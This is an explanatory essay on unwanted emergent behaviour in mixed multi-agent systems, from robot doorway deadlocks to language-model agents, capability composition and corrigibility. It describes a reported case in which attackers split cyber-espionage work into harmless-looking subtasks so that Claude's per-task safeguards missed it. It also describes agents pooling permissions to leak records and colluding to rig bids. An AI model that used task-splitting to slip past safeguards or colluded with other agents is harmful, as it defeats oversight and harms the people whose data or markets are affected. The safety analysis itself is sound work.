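# Unwanted emergent behaviour in decentralised systems of different agents, and how it is predicted and constrained at runtime

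## Mixed agents without a central controller

A growing number of technical systems consist of machines and programs that come from different makers, decide for themselves and have no common controller. Examples include delivery robots in a hospital, cars that form a convoy on a motorway, and software agents that deal with one another on behalf of different firms. Such a system can fail as a whole even when each member does exactly what its maker intended. The failure is then emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of the members and which none of them shows alone.

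### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose a warehouse buys two transport robots from different suppliers. Each supplier has tested its own robot among people, pallets and doors, and found it safe. The robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, and the doorway is only wide enough for one. Both follow a sensible rule, which is to stop when something that might move is in the way and wait until the path is clear. Each robot detects the other and stops, so they block each other until somebody pushes one aside.

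When two or more robots meet at a doorway, they compete for a resource with a capacity of one, according to *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such encounters. People manage this without thinking. One person slows down a little, the other goes first, and both stay close to the speed they prefer. Robots that only react to what is in front of them do worse. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) used a doorway 1.5 metres wide and a single-lane corridor 5 metres long as its test course, because earlier research had found that purely reactive controllers reach stand-offs in both. Under a different rule, robots can collide instead. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), two robots without a means of taking turns tried to enter a doorway at the same moment and collided. When they had a way to take turns,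 the second robot slowed down and followed the first through.

Chandra and colleagues attribute the deadlock to symmetry rather than to the robots having different suppliers. Two robots in the same position, with the same information and incentives, have several equally good ways to avoid each other and no basis for choosing one, so two robots of the same make would get stuck too. Having separate suppliers makes the problem harder to fix. A single supplier could let the robot with the lower serial number go first, but two suppliers who have never spoken may each invent a different rule. Suppose robot A gives way to whichever robot arrived first, and robot B gives way to a robot with a load. Both wait if B arrives first and only A has a load, and both go if A arrives first and only B has a load.

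Each robot here is an agent (or component), a part of the system that senses, decides and acts for itself. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and "stop and wait" is a fragment of one. The pair forms a decentralised system because no single part sees everything or decides for the others. The agents are heterogeneous because they have different makers, and they may also differ in design, abilities, goals or conventions. The differences can be physical, as in warehouses that now mix small carrier robots with autonomous forklifts, mobile arms and large stacker robots. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) explains that these machines take up different amounts of floor and move in different ways, so a planner that treats each one as a dot on a grid will get the conflicts wrong.

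Robot A's waiting is local behaviour. The fact that neither robot gets through is global behaviour, because it depends on both robots, and it can happen without an error in either robot's log. A specification states what behaviour is acceptable, and it can also be local ("robot A stops before it touches an obstacle") or global ("both robots reach their destinations"). Both robots met their local specifications, but nobody had written the global one. Neither supplier was well placed to write it, because the robots met only at runtime, when the system was already at work. At design time, when a system is built and tested, the maker of robot A had no reason to think of robot B.

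### "Never both" and "each eventually"

The two warehouse robots must meet at least two requirements. They must never be in the doorway at the same time, and each must eventually get through. Computer scientists give these requirements different names because they need different kinds of proof. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) calls the first kind a safety property, which states that something will not happen, and the second a liveness property, which states that something must happen. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

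The exact definitions came from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state for ever) and a property P as a set of executions, namely the acceptable ones. Write σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ, and σᵢβ for those states followed by some infinite continuation β. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β. At some identifiable point the bad thing has happened, and nothing afterwards can repair it.
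- P is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning α, there is a β such that αβ is in P. No beginning is ever hopeless.

Suppose a camera films the doorway. If one frame shows both robots inside, the safety property has failed at that frame. Footage of both robots waiting outside, however long, can't refute the liveness property, because one of them might still move in the next minute. Anyone checking a system at runtime has the same problem, since they only ever observe a finite beginning of its behaviour. The usual solution is to set a deadline. "Each robot gets through within two minutes" is a safety property because its violation has a definite moment, though somebody has to choose the time limit.

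Deadlock is the state in which each party waits for another and none can go on. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, with deadlock as the bad thing, while roboticists tend to discuss it under liveness. The two usages are compatible as long as the requirement that robots never lock each other in place is kept distinct from the requirement that each robot eventually gets through. The first requirement is weaker, because a robot could let an endless stream of others pass and never get its own turn, even though no deadlock occurs.

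Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a complete specification for the doorway will generally include both. One is easy to satisfy at the expense of the other. For example, switching both robots off prevents them from meeting in the doorway, but it also prevents them from passing through it.

Neither term means safety in the everyday sense. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Satisfying a safety property is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety in this sense. Two slim robots that squeeze past each other in the doorway violate the property but hurt nobody.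 If they both wait outside forever, they satisfy it, but somebody may die as a result if the doorway is a fire exit.

### Why there is no one in charge

When robots need the same passage, a central controller can send one through first. This often makes sense where a single owner can install such a controller. Böhm, Broy and colleagues noted in *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems* (2021) that operators still ran their fleets of transport robots centrally at the time. *Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a partly centralised system in which each robot plans its own path and a central node only resolves conflicts, by sending one of the robots a virtual red light. A fully central controller needs a lot of computation, and if it fails, the whole system stops.

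A central controller also needs authority over every member, which it often lacks in a mixed fleet. According to Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems*, suppliers of driverless transport vehicles each sold their own control system, and one supplier's system could not command another's vehicles. Two German industry associations drew up a common interface, VDA 5050, to change that. Even a common platform may have only partial access. Open Robotics' *A Common Language for Robot Interoperability* (2021) describes open software for coordinating mixed fleets and grades robots by what their vendors permit: some only report their position, others also accept a command to pause, others accept waypoints, and a few allow full control of their trajectory. If robot B only reports its position, the software can hold robot A back from the doorway but cannot tell B to wait.

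When a system spans several companies, there may be nobody who could own a central controller. The Internet is the standard example. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, Maier (1998) pointed out that each routing node forms its own estimate of how the network is connected, and that these estimates need not be complete or consistent. He also noted that no body can force anyone to adopt a standard. The arrangement works, but Maier added that it relies on good intentions and is vulnerable to nodes that misbehave, by accident or on purpose.

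Communication is another limit, since a robot in a wireless dead spot has to carry on without instructions. Cars forming a convoy may keep their full routes private, as Böhm and colleagues observe, so the others have to plan with partial information. Cars also join and leave convoys, and a factory may want to add a robot to a working fleet without stopping production. Böhm and colleagues sketch how such a fleet could share out its work without a central controller. A production machine broadcasts a delivery request. Each robot calculates a bid from factors such as its distance and battery charge, and sends it to the others. The robots then hold an election, and the winner adds the job to its queue. The fleet's goal is a global specification that no robot can meet alone: no machine should ever stop because it lacks material or because finished parts pile up around it.

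### What testing in advance can cover

Could the suppliers not simply test their robots together beforehand? For small numbers they could, and should. Suppose 20 types of agent are on the market. They form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of different types, or 210 if each type also meets its own kind. That is a manageable programme, and it would very probably find the stand-off at the doorway. Larger groups grow fast:

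| Groups that 20 agent types allow | Number |
|---|---|
| Two different types | 190 |
| Three different types | 1,140 |
| Four different types | 4,845 |
| Any two or more different types | 1,048,555 |
| Fleets of ten agents, repeats allowed | 20,030,010 |

Testing the million or so groups in the fourth row would take two years at one test a minute, day and night. Updating the software of one type would then invalidate the results for half of those groups, because 524,287 of them include that type.

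These figures overstate the problem in one respect. Chandra and colleagues find that a typical encounter at a bottleneck involves only about two to four agents, and there are 6,175 groups of that size, which a simulator could get through. But each group needs many tests. Lamport observed in 1977 that processes running side by side, each at its own pace, allow an enormous number of possible sequences of steps, which makes exhaustive testing impossible. Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and two that take twenty steps each can do so in about 138 billion. Differences in position, speed and load add further cases.

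The organisational obstacles are at least as hard to overcome. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of an online handbook of systems engineering, notes that there may be no budget for testing the whole and no one with the authority to order it, and that the owners update their systems on different schedules. Often the only good measure of how the whole performs comes from operation, or from models and simulation. The list of 20 types is also a simplification. Böhm and colleagues stress that such groups work in an open world, where they may encounter kinds of objects or partners that no designer knew about.

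### From systems of systems to language-model agents

SEBoK traces the phrase "system of systems" to 1971, when it mostly meant organisations. Maier gave it the definition that engineers still use, under which a system qualifies if its components can work usefully on their own and actually do so, under managers who run them at least partly for their own purposes. Size, complexity and distance do not matter. An air defence network without a single command qualifies, but a missile does not, because its motor has no use on its own. Maier also divided such systems by how much central direction they have, and today's standard scheme has four types, from "directed" systems, whose members normally serve a managed common purpose, to "virtual" ones, which have neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. He warned that developers tend to believe they have more control than they do. In the CrESt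 project, whose results Böhm and colleagues collected in 2021, 22 German partners from industry and research applied the idea to embedded systems, the computers inside cars, robots and production machines. These systems form groups only at runtime, so designers can fix the roles and interfaces beforehand but not who will take part.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of agent in these systems. In such an agent, a language model, of the kind behind chatbots, chooses the next action, such as sending a message, starting another program or placing an order. When one company's purchasing agent bargains with another company's sales agent, both of Maier's conditions hold, because each agent does useful work without the other and either owner can change its agent's model or instructions overnight. A supplier can read a hand-written rule such as "stop and wait", but a language-model agent's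 policy is harder to inspect because it lies in a trained network and a page or two of instructions. Its maker cannot list in advance what it will do with an unfamiliar message. For Maier, the architecture of a system of systems was largely its communication standards. Agents that exchange ordinary prose can deal with partners for whom nobody has written a standard, so these systems are quick to assemble, but much less about them is fixed at design time.

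The warehouse and the purchasing department therefore raise the same two questions. Why can the whole system fail when none of its parts does? What can anyone do about it while the system is running, when nobody selected its members to work together and nobody can see them all from one place?

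## What makes a behaviour emergent

Writers disagree about what counts as emergent. The question matters in practice because tests on single agents will probably miss a failure that comes from interaction. SEBoK's *Emergence* quotes a broad definition by the systems theorist Checkland, under which a property is emergent if it makes sense only for the whole and not for its parts. The stand-off at the doorway qualifies because it takes more than one robot. Almost everything that people build machines to do also qualifies.

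### New in kind, derivable only by simulation, or irreducible

AMADEOS, a European research project on systems of systems, looked for a definition of emergence that does not depend on what an observer knows. *Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (Bondavalli, Bouchenak and Kopetz, 2016) gives the project's definition, which is that a phenomenon of the whole is emergent if and only if it is new in kind compared with the non-relational phenomena of its parts. Non-relational phenomena are what a part has or does on its own, such as a robot's speed or battery charge. A phenomenon is new in kind if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to any part in isolation. Otherwise it is "resultant", like the total weight of a fleet.

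One of the book's examples is a seat-reservation program. Processes of type A lock the payment and then the seat, while processes of type B lock the seat and then the payment. Processes of the same type run together without trouble. When the types mix, an A process may hold the payment while a B process holds the seat, and both then wait forever. The description of a single process doesn't include a permanent halt, so the deadlock is emergent. It remains emergent under this definition even though computer scientists have fully understood it since about 1970.

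*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines emergence by how a behaviour can be derived. The definition applies to a system whose parts change state according to a rule. The system's external conditions are its starting state and everything that enters from outside. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. Simulation means applying the rule step by step, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead one wants to predict.

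Bedau's main example is Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles inside an area of 51 by 109 cells. The only known way to find this out is to run the game. Another five-cell pattern, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out where it will be after a million steps on an empty grid without running the game. The glider's path is therefore not weakly emergent, although Bondavalli and colleagues count the moving glider as emergent because no single cell moves.

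Strong emergence, the most demanding notion, requires a property that cannot be deduced, even in principle, from the laws that govern the parts. In the philosopher O'Connor's version, which Bedau criticises, the property also acts directly on the parts, with a causal power that does not come from them. Bedau accepts that this is logically possible but calls it "uncomfortably like magic". He also notes that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, most of them about 25 years old by then, which suggested that research on the idea was not thriving. Engineers have no evident use for strong emergence, since every step of a robot or program follows from its code, hardware and surroundings.

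### Four types, ordered by feedback

Bondavalli and colleagues conjecture that emergence is likely wherever a causal loop joins the two levels, so that the parts form the whole and the whole in turn constrains the parts. Fromm (2005), in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, had already made such feedback the basis of a classification:

- **Type I, nominal emergence.** The whole does not act back on its parts. In a clock, each gear has a fixed role that the designer chose. Fromm also puts gas pressure and avalanches here.
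- **Type II, weak emergence.** The whole influences its parts through one kind of feedback. Damping feedback keeps a school of fish together, and amplifying feedback drives fads and market bubbles.
- **Type III, multiple emergence.** Several feedbacks operate at once, some damping and some amplifying. Stock markets and ecosystems belong here, and roles appear and vanish as they develop.
- **Type IV, strong emergence.** A new system arises with a code of its own, as life did with genes and culture with language.

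Each type is less predictable than the last. Type I is predictable, Type II is predictable in principle though not in every detail, Type III is often chaotic, and Type IV is unpredictable even in principle. Fromm argues that Type IV involves nothing supernatural, only too many possible proteins or texts for anyone to calculate from physical laws which ones will occur. Because this is a limit on calculation, his Type IV is closer to Bedau's position than to O'Connor's.

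*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) turns the first two types into equations. Write pᵢ for the state of agent i, ṗᵢ for its rate of change, uᵢ for its control input, P for the states of all agents and t for time. Then:

- Type I: ṗᵢ = fᵢ(pᵢ, uᵢ, t)
- Type II: ṗᵢ = fᵢ(P, uᵢ, t)

In Type I, an agent's next move does not depend on the other agents. This is stricter than Fromm's wording and would move avalanches into Type II, because each grain of sand reacts to its neighbours. The equations describe internal dynamics that outsiders often cannot see. Someone watching ten drones hold a formation cannot tell whether each drone follows a preloaded path or keeps its distance from its neighbours. The difference may become visible only when one drone drops out.

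### Five test cases

The definitions come apart when one applies them to particular cases. The last column follows the equations above.

| Case | New in kind? | Derivable only by simulation? | Irreducible in principle? | Type by feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | Yes | Often | No | II |
| Deadlock at the doorway | Yes | No | No | II |
| Single faulty sensor | No | No | No | None |
| Explicit plan by two agents to cheat | Yes | Not once the plan exists | No | I once the plan is fixed |
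| New ability in one large model | Not at the level of the group | Possibly, from its artificial neurons | No | None at the level of the group |

A traffic jam is new in kind because it has a queue and a density, which a single car does not. We can show by arithmetic that a jam must form when more cars enter a road than can leave it. But predicting where a jam will start in dense traffic just below that limit usually takes a simulation, so only some facts about jams are weakly emergent.

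In the simpler doorway case, only the mutual waiting is new, because a lone robot can also wait forever, for instance behind a parked pallet. Anyone who has read both robots' rules can derive the stand-off in two lines, so it is not weakly emergent. Bedau's definition would therefore exclude one of the most common failures in mixed fleets.

Suppose that a faulty sensor reports an obstacle where there is none, and the robot stops. The fault would show up on a test bench with no other robot present, so no definition counts it as emergent. An ordinary fault can still have emergent consequences, such as the collapse of a network. Bondavalli and colleagues describe an industrial plant in which one serious fault sets off so many alarm messages that the communication network collapses.

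Two purchasing agents that agree in writing to rig a bid are harder to classify. Their collusion is new in kind, because neither agent could collude alone. Once they have a plan, though, their behaviour follows from its text, and each has a fixed role, like a gear in Fromm's clock. Finding out whether two given agents would ever make such a plan may still take a trial run. A written plan is easier for a supervisor to detect, because reading one agent's messages would expose it.

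Language model researchers also call an ability "emergent" when large models have it and smaller ones don't. This usage compares one model with another, whereas the definitions above compare a whole with its parts. If the parts are a model's artificial neurons, the ability to translate a sentence is a new kind of property that no single neuron has. In a group of agents, the model is one of the parts, so its new ability is a change in that part. This ability can alter how the group behaves, but it can be found by testing the model alone.

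### Language models that settle on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports the AI experiment most directly relevant to these definitions. The experiment tested whether a population of language-model agents would agree on a convention without central coordination, and whether that convention would reflect a bias that the individual agents lacked.

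A typical population had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step the program picked two at random, and each chose a name from a shuffled list of letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent's prompt contained its last five encounters and its score, but did not mention the wider population. Nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

Every population converged on one name when given ten to choose from. Populations of three of the four models did so within 15 population rounds, while those of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, at a similar speed. Some names won far more often than others, but individual agents of two models (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) already had preferences among the ten names on their first move, so the cleaner test used only two letters, Q and M. The table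 gives the results, along with those of a further test of how many stubborn agents it took to overturn an existing convention.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that settled on M | Stubborn agents needed to displace M | Stubborn agents needed to displace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
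| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from an even split. Llama 3 agents chose M first slightly less than half the time, yet all 40 of their populations settled on it. The result for Claude is much weaker, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The result also depends on the letters used. Llama 3 populations always settled on X over Y, but they split 24 to 16 between F and J, which could easily be chance.

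The bias came from how agents responded to their memories. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated a name that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. By the third encounter, they favoured M. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore succeeded more often, and each success made the next one more likely.

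The claim that the individuals were unbiased holds only for agents with an empty memory. A tester could find the lopsided responses by giving one agent many invented histories, but the outcome would still not be obvious. On their second move, Llama 3.1 agents leaned very slightly towards Q overall, yet every population ended on M, because the encounters determined which memories the agents acquired. The consensus is clearly new in kind. The collective bias is less clearly so, since a single agent can also prefer M, but explaining it requires a history of encounters that an isolated agent does not have.

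To test the effect of committed agents, Ashery and colleagues started with a population that had long agreed on one name and added a group that always used the other. If the group was larger than a threshold, everyone switched to its name; otherwise the population stayed mixed. The threshold ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which name was already established. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the name Q without any committed agents. A comparable experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

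All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer generations have replaced them, so the particular thresholds are weak evidence about current agents. A bigger limitation for mixed systems is that every population consisted of copies of one model, paired at random and choosing between meaningless labels. Ashery and colleagues left populations that mix different models to later work. Their advice that developers should test for bias in groups as well as in single agents does not depend on the exact numbers.

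### Is "emergent" another word for "unexplained"?

In a talk, *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby suspected that the concept of emergence was "more glitter than substance" and argued that a behaviour counts as emergent only until someone explains it. Traffic jams look emergent in a model where every car drives at its own speed. If the model also includes the rule that fast cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake, the jams follow from it. On this view, Bedau's weak emergence reflects the weakness of current theories. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports similar criticism from philosophers, including Wilson's objection that the notion describes what people know rather than how things are.

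Bedau's definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a being with unlimited knowledge and speed would have to simulate the R pentomino, a pattern in the Game of Life, to learn how it develops. He supports this with a result from computability theory. A universal computer can be built inside the Game of Life, so no general method can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down. That result does not rule out a shortcut for a particular pattern such as the R pentomino. It is also unclear exactly what counts as simulation. A computer that solves an equation for traffic flow in small time steps is a borderline case. *Emergence and Simulation* (2009) examines whether the boundary can be drawn sharply enough.

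The AMADEOS definition avoids the problem of shortcuts, but it is less independent of the observer than its authors hoped. They write that the glider's steady diagonal movement is clear to someone who looks at every fourth step. What someone chooses to observe, and how often, affects which phenomena there are to classify.

The ignorance objection is right that surprise depends on the observer, but the behaviour itself still depends on interaction. An engineer who has read the code of both warehouse robots can predict their stand-off at the doorway exactly. The stand-off still requires both robots, because either one alone in the building would go through every time. The engineer's knowledge makes the failure easier to prevent, but the remedy still has to account for both robots, for example by settling which one goes first.

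### Unwanted and unexpected

Rushby does find one use for the idea, which is examining failures that nobody predicted from the components or the design. Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, warned that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex, more interconnected and more widely distributed. He proposed a library of recognisable patterns, some of which Bondavalli and colleagues list: thrashing (in which a system spends its effort on overhead instead of useful work), unintended synchronisation, oscillation, deadlock, sudden phase changes and chaotic behaviour. Rushby points out that most of Mogul's examples concern operating systems and networks that became slow or unfair, and few involve outright failure.

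Networks can fail outright too. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a tree-shaped network that broadcast messages by sending them up to the root and then down every branch. If someone unplugs a cable, signals bounce back from the loose end, and a message that bounces looks like a new one on its way up. The network sends it to the root and down again, where it bounces again, and the cycle repeats as fast as the equipment allows. The failure combines reflection in the cable with broadcasting by the software, and the designers of the two had little reason to think of each other's work.

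In Rushby's terms this is an unanticipated interaction. He says a system of verified components can also fail because nobody thought to require a property that turned out to matter. He traces all such failures to ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do, or of how the components interact. Even a reader who rejects his view of emergence can use these three kinds of ignorance as a checklist.

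Bondavalli and colleagues sort emergent behaviour by whether designers expect it and whether it helps or harms. Designers build a system for the behaviour that is expected and beneficial, such as letting people withdraw cash abroad from an account at home. They can also guard against harm that they expect. Deadlock was unexpected and harmful when it first appeared, but it is now an expected harm, and computer science students learn several ways to deal with it.

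Unexpected harm is the most serious for safety because the usual defences depend on knowing what to look for. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, rests on a model of the design, and that model cannot include an effect nobody has thought of. Nobody can test for such an effect or estimate its probability either, and in a safety-critical system even a very small probability may be too high. A failure becomes expected once someone explains it, but new unexpected ones can appear whenever an owner updates a component or the surroundings change. Bondavalli and colleagues concluded in 2016 that designers cannot prevent every first occurrence.

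## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The buyer of a mixed fleet may get a safety certificate for each robot but none for the fleet. A buyer who trusts the fleet because each robot is certified assumes that acceptable behaviour is compositional, meaning that the whole has it whenever every part does. The two robots at the doorway are a counterexample. It is less obvious where the inference fails and under which conditions it would hold.

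### Comparing the verdicts

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, express the broken inference as a formula. Write πᵢ for the policy of agent i, π for the joint policy of all n agents acting together, and F for a specification that returns true or false. A system shows emergence if

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

where ∧ means "and". The right-hand side is true only if every single policy passes. Four combinations are possible:

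| Does every agent pass alone? | Does the whole pass? | Emergent by the formula? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Two robots use separate corridors |
| Yes | No | Yes | Two robots block each other at a doorway |
| No | Yes | Yes | Two robots carry a beam that neither can lift |
| No | No | No | One robot has a faulty sensor, and the two also block each other |

The formula detects differences between the whole and its parts, whether or not they do harm, so it flags welcome behaviour such as carrying the beam. In the faulty sensor case, the two robots still block each other through interaction, but one of them also fails its own test. The verdicts for the whole and its parts are therefore the same, and the formula misses the deadlock.

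Testers also often can't judge a policy in isolation. The requirement "both robots reach their destinations", for example, can't be checked on one robot. The tester has to choose an environment, and the result depends on that choice. The policy "stop and wait" passes in an empty building but fails if a pallet blocks the doorway. Altmann and colleagues note that one could treat the environment as another agent. This would make the tester's assumption explicit, but someone would still have to choose the environment.

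The paper later uses a narrower definition that avoids some of these problems. Each agent has its own local specification, and emergence means that every local specification holds while the intended global one fails. Under this definition the beam no longer counts as emergence, and nobody has to apply a statement about two robots to a single robot.

### Where the global goal gets lost

Altmann and colleagues trace the mismatch to two approximations. First, designers split the global specification into local ones that only come close to it. They can simulate what a set of joint actions leads to, but they usually can't work backwards from a desired result to the right action for each agent, and the agents may lack the information to carry out that action. Second, a programmer or a learning algorithm builds a policy for each local specification, and the policy meets it only most of the time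 or under certain conditions.

Imperfect policies are a familiar problem in all software, but in a group their errors add up. If 20 agents each meet their local specification 99% of the time, independently of one another, all 20 do so at once only about 82% of the time. Better training would raise that figure, but it would not reduce the error from splitting, which remains even if every agent meets its local specification perfectly, as with the robots at the doorway.

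The argument assumes that a correct global specification exists. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely manage to write down what they want from a system, and they leave that problem to others.

### Chasing coins and blocking a doorway

Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds, each with two agents, to show the effect. Some agents were planners, which calculated a short route through the map. Others used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and observed only their own position and that of the nearest target. Agents lost 1 point for every step and gained 50 for every target. The researchers prepared each agent without the other, then ran the two together, to imitate products from different vendors.

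In the first world, the agents had to collect coins in as few steps as possible. One agent started equally far from two coins. If it headed for the coin on the right, the other agent was closer and got there first, and the same thing happened at every later coin. In one layout with five coins, one agent collected all five in 20 steps while the other trailed it and got none. Both planners and learners behaved like this in 15 of 20 random layouts. The behaviour wasted effort but wasn't dangerous, since the team still collected every coin.

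The second world had two rooms joined by a door. Each agent needed to reach a target in the other's room, and both started at the same distance from the door. They arrived together and blocked each other until the program stopped the run after 30 steps, so neither reached its target.

| World | Agents | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Planners | The cost of a step varies by row, which makes one coin the cheaper choice | At least four steps fewer on average |
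| Coins | Learners | A coin counts as farther away if the other agent is on the route to it | At least four steps fewer on average |
| Doorway | Planners | The cost of a step varies by cell, which leads to a detour | Both targets reached, in 16.8 steps on average |
| Doorway | Learners | One agent visits an extra target first if both are equally far away | Both targets reached, in 13 steps on average |

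All four repairs break a tie, which fits the earlier finding that symmetry causes such stand-offs. Altmann and colleagues link these effects to Fromm's Type III emergence, which is often chaotic, but anyone with the map and both policies could have predicted them. The repairs came from people who had seen the failure and could change the costs or observations of both agents, and no supplier in a mixed fleet is in that position.

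The experiments are also very small. In the doorway test, training converged for only 6 of 10 random seeds (the starting values of the random number generator), and the reported success is for those 6 runs. The repair for coin-collecting learners can fail if the two routes cross only just before the coin. The results show that the mechanism exists and that small changes to local costs can remove it, but they give little indication of how often it would occur in a warehouse.

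### Harmless abilities that add up

The agents at the doorway fail because of what they do, but a group can also become dangerous because of what its members are able to do together. Suppose one office agent can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the company, while another can send external email but has no access to records. Neither can leak the records alone, but if they can exchange messages, the first can pass the records to the second, which can email them outside the company.

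Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this pattern into a theorem. It has four premises:

1. There is a finite set of capabilities, and an agent that has a capability keeps it.
2. Fixed rules state which capabilities together yield another. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything one can obtain from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears.
3. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.
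4. Agents that work together pool their capabilities, so agents with the sets A and B jointly have A ∪ B.

The theorem is that A and B can both be safe while A ∪ B is not, and one example proves it. Suppose the capabilities are a, b and c, c is forbidden, and the only rule is that a and b together yield c. Agent 1 has only a and agent 2 has only b. Each is safe, because cl({a}) = {a} and cl({b}) = {b}. The pair is unsafe, because cl({a, b}) = {a, b, c}.

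Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph in which an arrow from x to y means that x is enough to obtain y. Such a graph cannot represent the example correctly. An arrow from a to c would wrongly show agent 1 as dangerous alone, while leaving out all arrows would wrongly show the pair as harmless. Every path starts from a single capability, so in the graph the pair can reach only what one of the agents could already reach alone. Two safe agents will therefore always look safe together. Spera concedes that one can add an artificial node for "a and b", but only someone who had already noticed the combination would know to add it.

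In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its AI model Claude for cyber espionage. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the group used Claude to break the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. The group planned this combination, so the harm did not arise by accident from the agents' interaction, but the method defeated safeguards that assessed each subtask separately.

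### Is the theorem trivial?

The theorem could be seen as only restating the meaning of "and", and Spera accepts that the phenomenon is old. Logicians knew it from rule-based programs, and security specialists have long studied how an intruder can combine minor permissions into major ones. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), reduces the proof to one rule in Datalog, a logic language for databases, and adds that any system whose rules require several conditions at once will behave this way.

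Spera replies that the theorem is meant to address a common practice, not to solve a mathematical puzzle. Many developers validate components one by one and then connect them, and the theorem shows that this doesn't guarantee the whole is safe, however carefully they validate each one. The reply is sound as far as it goes, because one counterexample is enough to refute the universal claim that if every part is safe, the whole is safe. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for long experiments with groups of AI agents, similarly concludes that a model that passed its tests in isolation may behave unsafely among models from other vendors, so certification should also include tests in representative mixtures.

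A stricter test of single components could fix the problem, although Spera writes that better component design cannot. If every agent must lack capability a, and no rule produces a from anything else, then no combination of these agents can reach c. This works because "lacks a" is a compositional property, even though "cannot reach c" is not. In the office example, however, the test would bar every agent from reading customer records. Contract-based methods are meant to find local conditions that protect the whole system without forbidding so much.

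A more serious objection is that the model leaves out dynamics. It has no time, order of events or choices, and it describes what a group could do rather than what it will do. It cannot represent the doorway deadlock, in which the robots have every capability they need but nothing happens. Capabilities also cannot cancel each other out in the model, so adding an agent never makes a group safer, and a supervisor that blocks suspicious emails would make no difference. The theorem therefore covers failures of access and permission, but failures through timing or feedback need a different explanation.

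The paper's evidence about real systems is limited. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for tool-using AI agents and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This suggests such dependencies are common, but it doesn't show that any led to harm. The follow-up paper describes the same 900 records as sessions from a telecommunications deployment, which doesn't match the original account.

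Some of the other theorems are wrong. One is that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that two together never add more than the sum of what each adds alone. But in the three-capability example, a adds one capability alone, b adds one alone, and together they add three. Another is that it is computationally intractable to recognise a minimal dangerous combination, which is one that becomes safe if any member is removed. This can be done quickly by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out in turn. Neither error affects the proof that safe sets can have an unsafe union.

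Checking a known group is also fast, since it takes a single closure calculation on the agents' pooled capabilities. But the calculation needs a complete list of each agent's capabilities and of every rule that combines them. In a decentralised system with several owners, probably nobody has that list.

### Agents that accept correction in a group that does not

An agent's incentives can also change when it is among other agents. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason an agent might accept this willingly. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If it is unsure whether its action would do good, waiting has value because a sensible person will approve a good action and stop a bad one.

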